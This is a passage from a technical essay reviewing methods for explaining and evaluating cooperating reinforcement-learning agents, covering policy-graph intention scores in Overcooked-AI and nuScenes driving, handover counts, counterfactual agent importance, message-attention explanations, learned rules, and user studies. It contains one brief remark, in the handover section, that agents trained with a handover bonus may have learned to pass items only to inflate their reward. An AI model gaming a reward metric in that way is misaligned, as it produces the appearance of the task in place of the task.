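Even with unlimited data, a desire can get excellent scores and still give the explainee correct but useless explanations, such as "It went left because it wanted to move". If the desire to move has all the nodes in S_d and any of the four moves as its action, an agent that walks around the kitchen fulfils it every few steps, so both scores will be close to 1.

In partial defence, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that explainees write the desires themselves and will presumably choose goals that mean something to them. They also recommend reading the two scores together. If no threshold makes both reasonably high, either the agent is pursuing something else or it never learned the task. This rule identifies the random agent, but the desire "move" easily scores high on both.

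The random agent is more useful here as a baseline. It moves with probability two in three at every step, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5 before the algorithm looks ahead. "Move" therefore scores about as well for the random agent as for a trained one, so we learn nothing specific about the trained agent from this desire. By contrast, the desire to serve soup in Simple explains 15% of the time for PPO1 and almost none for the random agent. An explainee could report this gap for every desire, alongside the two scores.

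*Towards Responsible AI* offers another remedy by defining commitment over a whole recording instead of one node. It rates the agent's probability of success at each step on a scale from the lowest to the highest that any policy could achieve. The agent is committed to a goal if, from some step onwards, it stays above a threshold on this scale whenever the goal is still feasible and not yet practically certain. Steps where the agent's choices no longer affect the outcome don't count for or against it, so it gets no credit for a soup that its partner is about to cook anyway. "Move" would still pass, because an agent can always choose to stand still.

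#### Adding more desires

In the 2025 paper, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that an explainee could add further desires, such as picking up an onion when a pot has room. They see no drawback, since this would make more of the behaviour interpretable without affecting reliability.

Adding a desire doesn't change the intention scores of the existing desires, so a new desire to fetch onions has no effect on the intention to serve. It can, however, change the combined scores. In the five-node example with C = 0.5, an explainee who proposes only cooking gets an attributed share of 0.20 and an expected intention of 0.90. Adding the desire to serve raises the attributed share to 0.70 but lowers the expected intention to 0.74, because the method now also gives an explanation while the agent is waiting, when it is right only 55% of the time. If the explainee starts with serving alone, adding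 cooking raises the expected intention from 0.68 to 0.74. Whether reliability rises or falls depends on how the newly explained nodes compare with the old average.

The same paper acknowledges elsewhere that enough desires and a low enough threshold could explain everything an agent does, though the explanations would be wrong several times. A high C limits these errors, because the combined score has the same lower bound as the others. It doesn't remove the problem of lucky estimates, which grows with the number of desires because a rarely visited node with more values is more likely to have one above the threshold by chance.

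### Checking the predictions on new episodes

Most of these doubts could be settled by checking the predictions against episodes that played no part in building the graph. An intention value is a forecast, and forecasters have a standard test called calibration: of all the events they gave an 80% chance, about 80% should happen. Neither of the Overcooked-AI papers reports such a test, but it would need only recordings:

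1. Divide the recordings by whole episodes, for example 1,200 to build the graph and 300 to test it. Neighbouring steps of one episode are too alike to put on both sides.
2. Fix the discretiser, the desires, C and a deadline, such as 20 steps, before looking at the test episodes.
3. Compute the probability that the agent fulfils each desire within the deadline, starting from each node.
4. At every step of the test episodes, look up this probability and note whether the agent met the deadline. Leave out the last 20 steps of each episode, where the outcome may be unknown.
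5. Group the steps by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each group with the share that came true.

The result might look like this invented one.

| Predicted probability | Steps | Average prediction | Share fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 400 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 500 | 0.80 | 70% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1,100 | 0.97 | 80% |

The average prediction over all 2,000 steps is 0.85, but the agent fulfilled the desire after only 72.5% of those steps. The explanations are least trustworthy where the graph gives the highest probabilities, and an explainee couldn't have known this from the expected intention.

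If an agent waits for 50 steps and then fails to serve, those 50 steps amount to one failure, so the margin of error should be calculated from the variation between episodes. Steps in nodes missing from the graph should be counted separately, because leaving them out would favour discretisers that produce many such steps.

A reverse test would count how many of the agent's servings had no attributed intention shortly before them. The published scores leave out these misses. If an agent often serves soup from nodes where its intention value was 0.3, the expected intention stays high because the average excludes those nodes.

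### The revision procedure

What Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do with new episodes is use them to improve the graph. The explainee records a fresh run of the agent (or samples one from the graph, if the agent is unavailable), plots every intention value over time, and looks for two kinds of stretch:

- In an unintentional stretch, no value reaches the threshold. Perhaps the agent has no goal at the time, or perhaps it has one that the explainee didn't think of.
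- In an unfulfilled stretch, an intention reaches the threshold but then falls below it, or stays high for a long time without result. The agent may have given priority to a conflicting goal, it may be behaving irrationally, it may have a hidden desire, or the discretiser may be merging situations in which the agent behaves differently.

The explainee can then propose new desires, put the existing ones in order of priority, change the predicates or correct the agent.

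The published example is a run of HPPO in Random 0, where HPPO depends on the human-imitation agent to pass it onions and dishes across the counter.

Between about steps 40 and 70, HPPO has a high intention to cook in both pots, and it finally uses the second. The routes to the two pots differ only in whether it goes up or right just before interacting, and further analysis showed that this choice is random. Since filling one pot first saves time, the authors recommend that HPPO give one pot priority. Here the procedure revealed a weakness in the agent, although the explainee could also remove the period of unfulfilled intention by merging the two desires into one.

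From about step 200 to step 280, HPPO has no attributed intention. Both pots contain finished soup, so the only useful thing it can do is serve, which requires a dish. Its partner keeps putting onions on the counter instead. The partner's behaviour therefore causes the gap in the explanation. The 2025 paper estimates that HPPO spends 80% of its time in this layout waiting for onions. Adding a desire to pick up a dish wouldn't fill the gap as long as no dish arrives.

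From step 300 to the end, HPPO stands next to the service tile holding soup and doesn't serve it. There is an onion on the counter, which never happened in the recordings, and the plot uses values below zero to mark the missing nodes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that HPPO has learned to keep the counter clear of onions, because a full counter leaves no room for dishes, and that an onion appearing while its hands were full disrupted its behaviour. They suggest training it further on such cases.

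Their suspicion that HPPO wants to clear the counter is a hypothesis about a desire, and the existing predicates would be enough to test it. HPPO's side of the kitchen has no onion supply, so any onion within its reach must be on the counter. The explainee could look at nodes where HPPO has empty hands and neither pot has room for another onion. If HPPO still usually picks up the onion, it can't be doing so to cook soon, which would support the suspicion. The paper doesn't report this test.

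The procedure works well for finding problems, since each of the three stretches led to a specific, checkable account of what was happening in the kitchen. It is riskier as a way to raise the scores, because an explainee who keeps adding desires until the gaps disappear will get a high attributed share for almost any agent. The final scores should therefore come from episodes that nobody looked at during the revision.

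### From the kitchen to the road

The largest later application is Montese and colleagues' study of recorded city driving. They used 830 trajectories from nuScenes, a public dataset of 40-frame scenes lasting about 20 seconds each. Although the paper refers to an autonomous vehicle, people drove the cars that collected the data. Since nuScenes doesn't label the driver's actions, the team derived labels such as "brake" and "turn left" from speed, acceleration and steering angle.

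The discretiser has eleven predicates, which cover the car's speed, steering and position in its lane, its next turn, and whether there are stop signs, crosswalks, traffic lights, pedestrians, cyclists or other objects ahead. Their values can combine in 122,880 ways, but there are only 33,200 frames. Most combinations never occur, but many of the nodes that do occur probably have few visits, and lucky estimates are most common at such nodes.

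Montese and colleagues tested nine safe desires and four unsafe ones with C = 0.5.

| Desire | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire at all | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

They conclude that a significant part of the driving is interpretable and that the explanations are reliable. But only one desire, lane keeping, comes up often. It applies whenever the car is moving forwards in line with its lane and isn't about to turn, and the driver fulfils it by going straight, accelerating or braking. Almost all ordinary driving fits this description. Lane keeping is a realistic version of "move", and it probably accounts for most of the 75.7%. The study has no random driver for comparison.

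The unsafe desires also need careful reading. The desire to ignore a stop sign applies when the car is moving near a stop sign with no relevant traffic light, and any action other than braking or stopping fulfils it. A careful driver who rolls towards the sign for half a second before braking therefore counts as ignoring it, and may do so again when pulling away. The table supports this reading. Safe desires cover 75.4% of the time, unsafe ones 6.2% and all of them together 75.7%, so a safe and an unsafe intention must coincide for 5.9% of the time, a figure the paper does not report. Nearly every moment with an unsafe intention also has a safe one. A better desire would require the car to pass the sign without having stopped, which takes more than a single action to define.

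#### What the method found in the data

When the team built separate graphs for day and night, the intentions to obey and to ignore stop signs both disappeared at night. A change in behaviour can't explain this, because the two desires together cover every action near a stop sign, so at least one must have a value of 0.5 or more wherever the car moves near one. If both scores are zero, the night graph has no nodes in which the car moves near a stop sign. Montese and colleagues suggest incorrect labels, limits of the car's vision system or night drives in areas without stop signs, any of which could explain the missing nodes.

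In one scene, the car was moving into the lane to its left when another vehicle cut in, and the car braked almost to a halt. The plotted intention to change lanes rose noticeably later than the recorded manoeuvre began. The team traced the delay to the dataset's map, which lacked part of a lane divider, so the predicates misdescribed the car's position.

In the same scene, the method could not explain well why the car braked. The strongest intention was to change lanes to the right, at 0.589, but the best available reason for braking was a 20% chance of slightly increasing the intention to change lanes to the left. The team concludes that the list of desires is missing one, such as avoiding obstacles, so the method was most informative where its explanation failed, as in the kitchen.

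#### Later work

The group had studied driving since at least 2024, when Montese applied policy graphs to it in her master's thesis, *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving*. Her 2026 paper lists a second driving study, from 2025. *Ladder of intentions*, a more general framework, sorts questions about an agent by the part of its reasoning that could answer them. It is meant to cover agents with hand-written beliefs and goals, reinforcement learning agents and agents built on large language models.

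Montese now wants to explain how an agent chooses between several intentions. Existing methods mostly assume that an agent pursues one goal, or a set of goals that don't affect each other. She plans to map which intentions conflict, which help each other and which are independent. The car in the scene above, for example, might have given up changing lanes to stay safe. The "Any" score can't represent such a choice, because it keeps only the largest value in each node. HPPO's two pots are a smaller example of the same problem, since each onion can go into only one.

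## Measuring cooperation between agents

All the scores so far describe one agent at a time, but calculating them for both members of a pair can show how the two divide the work. In the Simple layout, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found one server and one cook in each pair. The intention scores show this division, but the number of soups can't, because the reward would be the same whichever agent did which job. In other layouts, though, the intention scores leave out one of the two agents.

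### The agent that never touches a pot

In Random 0, the agent on the left of the counter (PPO2 in one pair and HAg, the human-imitation agent, in the other) can't reach the pots or the service tile, where all three published desires are fulfilled. Its intention values are therefore all 0, which makes it look like an agent that never learned the task.

Every soup needs three onions and a dish from the left side. If one soup is worth 37 points, as the published scores suggest, the jointly trained pair delivers between ten and eleven soups per episode. PPO2 must therefore pass about 43 items across the counter in 400 steps, or about one every nine steps.

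The explainee could give the left agent its own desire, "place an onion on the counter". S_d would contain the nodes where the agent holds an onion and can reach a free counter tile, and the action would again be "interact". The published discretisers appear to lack a predicate for free counter tiles, so the explainee would have to add one. In this kitchen, the method seems to attribute an intention for about the last seven steps before each fulfilment. With one desire for onions and another for dishes, PPO2's attributed intention probability might therefore rise from 0 to well over half.

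The same desire, "place an onion on the counter", would overrate HAg's cooperation. In the recorded run, HAg kept putting onions on the counter while HPPO waited for a dish. It would have scored well throughout, although the onions were useless and may have taken up the space for a dish. Narrower desires, such as "place an onion while a pot has room" and "place a dish while soup is cooking or ready", would avoid this mistake. They are easy to write down because the left agent's nodes already include the condition of the pots, but the explainee has to know what the team needs before proposing them.

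### Who gets the credit

A narrow desire counts as fulfilled once the onion is on the counter, even if nobody collects it. The explainee could instead propose that the left agent wants its onions to end up in a pot, but a graph of one agent represents the partner as part of the environment.

Take three invented teams in which half of the left agent's onions reach a pot:

- In team A, the left agent passes every onion and the right agent ignores half of them.
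- In team B, the left agent passes only half of its onions and the right agent uses them all.
- In team C, the left agent passes every onion and the right agent tries to use them all, but half of them end up where it can't reach them.

The left agent's intention value is 0.5 in all three teams. The agent's graph distinguishes team B from the other two because it records the agent's own choices in P(a|s) and everything else in P(s′|a,s). It can't distinguish team A from team C, because an unhelpful partner and an awkward kitchen both lower the same transition probability. Montese's potential intention has the same limit because it separates the agent's choices from everything else, but not the partner's effects from the kitchen's.

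A joint graph would help by recording both agents' actions at each step, so the transition probabilities P(s′|a₁,a₂,s) would no longer depend on how the partner chooses its actions. But with six actions per agent, each node's counts would be split among 36 action pairs, leaving far fewer observations for each. A joint graph would also still record only what happened. If PPO2 fills the pot and PPO1 serves the soup, the graph doesn't show whether PPO1 would have filled the pot if PPO2 had stood still.

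Four measures from 2025 and 2026 assess the team more directly. Two work from recordings without intervening. One counts useful handovers and also requires a statement of the team's goal, while the other is a static metric that compares logical rules. The remaining two intervene, either by making agents act at random or by removing messages between them.

### Handovers that end in a soup

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, count how often one agent's action makes another agent's action possible. They describe actions in STRIPS, a notation for planning problems. It lists the facts that must hold before an action (its preconditions), the facts that the action makes true and the facts that it makes false. An action by a giver and a later action by a receiver form an interdependence if

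add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's action),

which means that everything the giver's action makes true is a precondition of the receiver's. Putting an onion on the counter makes "onion on counter" true, and the partner can't pick the onion up unless that is true.

The interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions:

- The object ends up in a state that belongs to the team's goal, for example as part of a soup.
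- The object doesn't go round in circles. The giver never gets it back in the same state, and the receiver didn't already have it in that state earlier.

The inputs are a recording of both agents, a translation of each state into facts, and the goal. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) assumed in a preprint that the agents take turns. In the published version, which has the same title, the agents can act at the same time.

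The literal formula is too strict. For example, putting an onion down also leaves the giver's hands empty, which isn't a precondition for picking the onion up. The designer has to leave such facts out or require only that the two lists overlap. The designer also has to decide how to handle delayed effects. In Simple, the server depends on the cook, but the soup is ready only 20 steps after the third onion goes in, so no single action by the cook immediately makes "soup ready" true.

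#### Results with people and a scripted partner

The team tested four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, which were designed to work with unfamiliar partners. Each had trained with a varied population of artificial partners. The tests used two Overcooked layouts. In Forced Coordination, also called Random 0, neither player can make soup alone. In Counter Circuit, a corridor runs around a central counter, and players can either carry onions around it or pass them across.

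The table shows average results with human partners. The paper gives the rewards and the counts. The counts per soup are calculated from them, at 20 points per soup.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: reward | Constructive interdependences | Per soup | Forced Coordination: reward | Constructive interdependences | Per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 0.5 | 56.87 | 11.37 | 4.0 |
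| MEP | 50.00 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 44.10 | 8.69 | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 0.7 | 60.55 | 12.05 | 4.0 |
| FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 35.34 | 7.06 | 4.0 |

In Forced Coordination, every team has about four constructive interdependences per soup, one for each of the three onions and one for the dish, so the average count is about four times the number of soups. Biswas and colleagues report a correlation between reward and interdependence of 0.81 in this layout but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. The first correlation follows from the floor plan, so it is weak evidence about the agents.

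The handover count is informative in Counter Circuit, where teams can choose how to work, but it depends partly on how much soup a team makes. COLE has the highest count, while FCP, which earns the least, has the most handovers per soup. Comparisons between teams should therefore include both the total count and the count per soup.

Two players who work separately can do well, so a low count isn't a failure in itself, but it is if the partner is trying to cooperate. To test this, Biswas and colleagues paired the agents with a scripted partner in Counter Circuit that only puts onions on the counter. HSP and FCP ignored every onion and earned nothing. COLE left 89% of these attempts unanswered and MEP 76%. With human partners in the same layout, the four agents left between 70% and 98% unanswered. The scripted test is the best evidence in the paper, because it keeps the partner's behaviour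 fixed and shows whether the agent adapts to it.

Some of the other numbers appear inconsistent. The count for MEP with the scripted partner is 0.83 in the table and 1.83 in the text. The paper also compares each agent's count with the count for two players who both follow the cooperative script. This baseline should be the same for every agent, but it is 4.4 for COLE, 6.6 for MEP and 0 for the other two, without explanation.

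#### A standard for explanations

Constructive interdependence measures cooperation rather than explanation quality, but it could be used to check explanations. Suppose a policy graph gives the probability that an onion on the counter will end up in a delivered soup. An auditor could list every onion the left agent put down in new episodes and note which became part of a constructive interdependence. A good explanation would give high probabilities to those onions and low probabilities to the ones HAg piled up while HPPO waited for a dish. This is the calibration test from the previous section, applied to an outcome that depends on both agents.

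The standard would be incomplete, because Biswas and colleagues count only cases where one action enables another. They do not count staying out of the partner's way, although this is the main difficulty in Simple. The count also does not show whether the receiver needed help. Collecting an onion from the counter counts the same whether the agent was standing next to the onion supply or was saved a long walk to it.

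That matters if the count becomes a target. A preliminary experiment added 0.3 times the count to the reward while training FCP, MEP and HSP for 5 million steps. The count rose in all three, while the task reward stayed about the same. The unchanged task reward is a little disappointing if cooperation was supposed to make the teams more efficient. The extra handovers may have been useful practice for working with cooperative partners, or the agents may simply have learned to pass onions because passing increased their reward.

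### Randomising one agent at a time

EMAI, a method from 2025, asks which agent matters most at each moment. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, define an agent's importance as the change in the team's reward when the agent acts at random. Trying every agent at every step would take far too many runs, so they train a second set of agents to do the choosing:

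1. They run the original team 500 times to estimate its normal reward.
2. They give each team member a "masking agent", which sees what that member sees and decides at every step whether to replace its action with a random one.
3. They train the masking agents together to keep the team's reward close to normal, with a bonus for each action they replace.

The masking agents learn to randomise the actions of members whose choices make little difference at that moment, so a low probability of masking indicates high importance. The method doesn't need the original agents' networks, but it does need the environment and the ability to override the agents' actions.

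To test the ranking, Chen and colleagues randomise the agent that EMAI considers most important at each step and compute

RRD = |R_e − R_o| / |R_r − R_o|,

where R_o is the team's normal reward, R_e the reward when EMAI picks the agent to randomise, and R_r the reward when chance picks it. If a team normally earns 100 points, drops to 40 with EMAI's choices and to 70 with random choices, its RRD is 60/30 = 2. A value of 1 means that the ranking is no better than chance.

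EMAI scored between 1.22 and 4.34 across seven tasks, higher than three other methods in every task. Five of the tasks were battles or football scenes against a built-in opponent. The other two were purely cooperative navigation tasks, where EMAI scored 2.83 and 3.63, compared with 2.39 and 2.86 for the next-best method. In the battle with the most agents, EMAI scored 1.60, while two of the other methods scored below 1.

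This test is close to what EMAI trained for, since both involve randomising agents and measuring the reward. Two other tests are more independent of that training. Chen and colleagues added noise to the observations of the agent that each method rated most important, and separately replaced some of that agent's actions with ones from successful episodes. In one of the navigation tasks, the noise lowered the reward by 23.6 points when EMAI chose the agent and by about 18 when the other methods did. The replacements raised the reward by 12.6 points with EMAI and by 8.0 to 10.6 with the other methods. EMAI also had the largest average effect in every other task. In a survey of 36 people, 75% thought EMAI's choices matched their intuition better than the other methods' choices did.

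#### What importance leaves out

The formula does not account for the direction of the change. If an agent keeps blocking a corridor and random moves would get it out of the way, randomising its actions raises the reward, so the agent counts as important. A reader who takes importance to mean helpfulness would wrongly conclude that the agent was helping.

RRD also depends on team size. Suppose that only one of two agents matters and that losses add up over the steps. Random choice picks that agent half the time, so a perfect ranking has an RRD of 2. With ten agents, its RRD would be 10. If all the agents matter equally, a perfect ranking scores 1, the same as a useless one. RRD scores can therefore fairly compare methods on one task, but not teams.

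The second problem would come up in Random 0, where either agent can stop production. The random agent in the Overcooked-AI studies is a crude version of the same intervention. When it replaced PPO1 in Random 0, the pair lost 98% of its reward. PPO2 would probably be about as important, which would correct the impression that it does nothing. But the explainee wouldn't learn from importance alone that PPO2 supplies the onions and PPO1 cooks them.

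### Which messages matter

Some teams coordinate by exchanging messages. Their policies often use a graph neural network, in which each agent is a node and each edge carries information from one agent to another. This graph is different from a policy graph, whose nodes are situations. In a graph attention network, each agent assigns weights to the incoming messages and to its own information, and these weights add up to 1.

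An explanation of such a policy can be a subgraph that contains the most influential edges. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested three ways of finding it:

- GraphMask keeps or drops each edge and looks for the smallest set that leaves the output nearly unchanged.
- GNN-Explainer gives each edge a strength between 0 and 1 and looks for the subgraph that carries the most information about the output.
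- Attention Explainer simply presents the network's own attention weights.

Let F(G) be the network's output with the full graph, F(G_S) its output with only the explanation, and F(G∖G_S) its output with only what the explanation leaves out. The four scores are

- positive fidelity, |F(G) − F(G∖G_S)|, which should be large because removing the important messages should change the output,
- negative fidelity, |F(G) − F(G_S)|, which should be small because the important messages should be enough,
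- delta fidelity, which is positive fidelity minus negative fidelity,
- unfaithfulness, 1 − exp(−KL), where KL measures how far the action probabilities under the explanation are from the original ones. It is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

Suppose an agent steers by 40 degrees with all the messages, 36 with only the highlighted ones and 10 with only the rest. Positive fidelity is 30, negative fidelity is 4, and delta fidelity is 26.

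The tests used teams of three, four and five agents in three simulated tasks: reaching separate destinations without colliding, getting through a narrow passage, and finding a landmark. The agents could not sense each other, so they could learn about their teammates only through messages. Over 50 runs of each setting, GNN-Explainer tended to have the best delta fidelity and GraphMask the worst. On unfaithfulness, Attention Explainer was slightly better than GNN-Explainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly worse in the other four.

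#### Training agents to be easier to explain

Kailas and colleagues then added a penalty during training for high entropy in the attention weights, so each agent learned to concentrate on fewer messages. Attention Explainer became the best method in all three tasks. GraphMask's subgraphs came closer to being sufficient, but removing them changed the output less than before, so its delta fidelity stayed almost the same.

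The theoretical argument for the penalty is that sharper attention increases the distance between the explanation and what it leaves out. By the paper's own formula, this is true only once a single weight exceeds one half. With five agents, for example, weights of 0.2 each give the same distance as weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, although the entropy falls from 2.32 bits to 1 bit. The experiments support the penalty better than the proof does.

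The penalty had little effect on success rates in most settings, but teams of three and four took on average 29% and 42% longer, respectively, to find the landmark. These times varied a great deal between runs. An auditor who receives a finished team can't use the penalty, because it changes the team being explained.

Sharper attention also doesn't necessarily mean better cooperation. The messages an agent attends to include its own information, so an agent that ignores all the others has perfectly concentrated attention. If every agent did this, a subgraph connecting each agent only to itself would faithfully explain their behaviour. Measuring cooperation would require checking which edges are in the subgraph, and the four scores don't capture this.

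The evaluator calculates all four scores one step at a time, removing messages and comparing the recomputed output with the original, but doesn't let the team carry on from there. The scores therefore identify messages that change an agent's next action, whether or not they help the team finish. For example, a misleading message that sends an agent into a wall would count as influential.

### Comparing the agents' rules

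One might also want to know whether two agents on a team follow the same strategy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) learns readable rules from recordings of each agent and compares them. As with a policy graph, people choose the predicates. The program ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the observed actions.

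Their cooperative test is RWARE, a simulated warehouse in which two agents carry requested shelves to a goal and then put them back. The warehouse has 32 shelves, two of which are requested at any time, and each agent sees only the 7 by 7 square of cells around it. Under one learned rule, an agent moves forward when it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

The first score, the activation rate, is the share of an agent's actions that its rules would also have produced. If an agent loaded a shelf 50 times and the rules for loading applied on 40 of them, the rate is 80%. The score doesn't count false alarms, where the rules produce an action the agent didn't take, so rules that allowed every action in every situation would get 100%.

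In the warehouse, the rate for the whole set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Veronese and colleagues rightly take the rise as a sign that the rules increasingly match the behaviour, but if the figure is a share of all actions, the rules still miss at least 70% of what the agents do at the end of training. (The paper describes the figure as a sum over the separate actions, which would make the average rate even lower.) The exception was loading, whose rate grew much more than those of the movements and stayed fairly high when the team tested the rules on recordings from larger and harder warehouses.

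The second score, feature coverage, is the share of the conditions in the rules that use a given predicate. The paper lists ten rules for one warehouse agent, which contain 24 conditions, not counting numerical limits. Ten concern what the agent is carrying, eight the requested shelves, three the goal and three the other agent, so the predicate for the other agent has a coverage of 12.5%. This predicate also had relatively little influence across all runs, and scrambling its values lowered the activation rate less than scrambling those of the other predicates. Veronese and colleagues suggest that a designer could drop it.

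The rules suggest, surprisingly for a cooperative task, that these agents may pay little attention to each other and that the second one may mostly add labour. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the missing 70% may include most of the moments when the agents avoid each other in the aisles.

#### Does a small distance mean good teamwork?

The remaining two scores compare two agents' rules. Both use the overlap between two sets, which is the number of shared elements divided by the number of distinct elements across both sets.

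- Syntactic distance is 1 minus the overlap between the conditions that lead to the same action. If one agent has three rules for loading, the other has two, and one rule is common to both, the distance is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.
- Semantic distance is 1 minus the overlap between what the two sets of rules produce in the same situation, averaged over many situations. If one agent's rules produce "forward" and the other's produce "forward" and "left", the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

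Syntactic distance is very sensitive to wording. A rule that applies up to one cell away and the same rule with a limit of two cells count as entirely different. This may be why the syntactic distance between the warehouse agents hardly fell during training, whereas the semantic distance fell for every action except turning right. The published definition of semantic distance doesn't cover the case where neither agent's rules produce anything, which makes the overlap 0/0. With such low activation rates, this could happen often.

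Veronese and colleagues interpret the falling distance in the warehouse as a sign that collaborators increasingly agree. They also tested Simple Adversary, a game in which two agents protect a landmark from a third. The two defenders stayed almost as far from each other as from their opponent, and the researchers suggest that each had learned to cover a different landmark. Both interpretations are reasonable, but together they mean that the distance can't measure how well two agents cooperate. In Simple, a cook and a server should be far apart because they do different jobs. Two agents with identical rules might both run for the same onion and block each other.

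The semantic distance between PPO1 and PPO2 could still support a claim about specialisation. If it were large in Simple and the intention scores showed that one agent serves and the other cooks, two different methods would provide evidence that the pair had divided the work.

### Shared intentions

None of these four measures tests whether the agents have a joint intention, meaning that both aim at the same result and adjust their own part to what the other needs. Constructive interdependence comes closest, because it tracks an onion from one agent to the other and into the soup. But if the left agent in Random 0 put down every onion it picked up, regardless of what was happening on the other side, and its partner collected them, the left agent would have many constructive interdependences without needing to pay attention to its partner.

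A better test would change what the partner needs. An experimenter could fill both pots in Random 0 and see whether the left agent switches from onions to dishes. A weaker version, which needs no intervention, would use the policy graph to compare how often the left agent passes a dish when soup is ready and when the pots are empty. HAg would do badly in the part of the recorded run where HPPO waited for a dish.

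An agent that does switch might be responding only to the pots, having learned that dishes earn points when soup is ready. To check this, the experimenter could keep exactly one pot of soup ready in every trial and put a dish in the partner's hands in half of them, so that a second dish is useless for the moment. The agent should pass fewer dishes in those trials if it takes its partner into account, and just as many if it responds only to the pots. The discretisers D2 and D4 record what the partner holds, so existing recordings may already contain enough of both situations for a first comparison.

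## Testing explanations on people

The attributed intention probability measures how often an answer is available, but not whether anybody understands it. PPO1's score in Random 0 would still be 77% if a programmer replaced the word "serve" with random letters in every answer. A test with people is needed to find out whether an explainee can comprehend and use the answers, which is what Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues mean by interpretability.

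The published answers are not easy to read. In one, HPPO interacts with a pot to further its desire to serve, "as it has a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01". An engineer who knows the method can get some meaning from this, but a cook sharing a kitchen with HPPO probably couldn't.

A clear answer can also lead to a wrong prediction. In the driving scene that Montese and colleagues analysed, the car's strongest intention was to change lanes to the right, and the method's plan for doing so was to accelerate while turning right. The car braked instead. With a commitment threshold (C) of 0.5, this moment counts as interpretable, but a passenger who believed the answer would have expected the wrong action.

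Neither group reports a user study. Montese and colleagues plan to study how the explanations affect non-experts' trust, but trust alone would be a poor test, because a wrong explanation can also raise trust if it is convincing. The closest evidence comes from studies that tested other explanations of cooperating agents on people.

### Explaining a rescue team

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) explains the behaviour of robot teams under central control, where a single policy observes the whole situation and chooses every robot's action. In the main example, a drone and two ground robots must rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. The rescue requires the drone and one ground robot, the obstacle requires both ground robots, and any robot can fight the fire.

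They built a joint graph in which each node describes all the robots at once. Even for this small team, the graph had 63 nodes and 577 transitions, so their program charts only the most probable route from start to finish. The chart has a row for each robot and a column for each step at which the team completes a task. In the example, it shows the drone and a ground robot rescuing the victim, then both ground robots removing the obstacle, and finally the drone fighting the fire.

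The program also uses the graph to answer three kinds of question:

- "When does the drone rescue the victim?" The program looks for the shortest logical rule that separates the nodes where this happens from the rest. The answer is that the drone and at least one ground robot must detect the victim.
- "Why don't the ground robots remove the obstacle here?" The program compares the current situation with those in which they do remove it, and lists what is missing.
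- "What does the drone do when it detects the victim?" The program gives the most frequent relevant action, which is to rescue the victim.

The program discards robots and predicates unrelated to the task before it looks for a rule. Without this filter, the first answer includes whether a ground robot detects the fire and omits the drone's need for a partner. But the filter relies on the designers' description of which robots each task needs, so the designers supplied some of what the answers convey about cooperation.

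*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies robots that each follow their own policy and see only nearby cells, so the order of the tasks can vary between episodes. It introduces a summary diagram with a node for each task, labelled with the robots that did it, and arrows showing the order in which each robot did its tasks. Suppose one robot clears a door and then lifts a beam, while another checks the stairs and then helps with the beam. The door and the stairs each get an arrow to the beam, but no arrow connects them, so the diagram doesn't specify which was done first.

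The answers use these gaps to separate what must happen from what may. A "when" answer might list one task that the robots must complete first and another that they may need to complete. A "what" answer lists the tasks that will come next and those that may.

### Scores and ratings

Boggess and colleagues recruited adults through university mailing lists and paid bonuses for correct answers. Each participant tried both the new method and a comparison method.

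| Study | New method | Comparison | Participants | Correct with new method | Correct with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, summaries | chart | animation of the same route | 116 | 1.8 of 2 | 0.9 of 2 |
| 2022, answers | with filter | without filter | 116 | 5.2 of 6 | 2.3 of 6 |
| 2026, summaries | task order across robots | a separate policy graph for each robot | 20 | 4.25 of 6 | 3.1 of 6 |

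Another 2026 study, with 21 participants, compared answers that contained both "must" and "may" with merged answers from the robots' separate graphs, which contained only certainties. Participants did significantly better with the "must" and "may" answers on all three kinds of question. The differences were between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations, compared with about one in the 2026 summary study.

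All these differences are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01), but the 2022 tests have a flaw. Boggess and colleagues call them paired t-tests, which compare each person's two scores and with 116 people would have 115 degrees of freedom. The paper gives 462 and 1,390, which are 116 × 4 − 2 and 116 × 12 − 2, so the tests seem to treat every answer as if it came from a different person. That exaggerates the precision. It doesn't threaten the conclusion, though, because even the least favourable correlation between people's two scores would leave t-values of about 10 and 12. (This check is not in the paper.)

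The ratings are less clear. Participants rated each method after using it, from 1 to 5, for understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, usefulness for answering the questions, reliability and trust. The filtered answers of 2022 and the "must" and "may" answers of 2026 scored higher on all seven. For the summaries, however, only completeness differed significantly in either study. People rated the animation slightly higher than the chart for understanding, reliability and trust, even though they answered twice as many questions correctly with the chart. From the ratings alone, the two would have seemed about equally good.

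Even the completeness result is weak within each study. With seven independent ratings and no real difference, there is a 30% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The result is more believable because completeness ranked first in both studies. Before giving their ratings, participants in the 2026 summary study learned how many questions they had answered correctly, which may have influenced the ratings.

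### What counted as a correct answer

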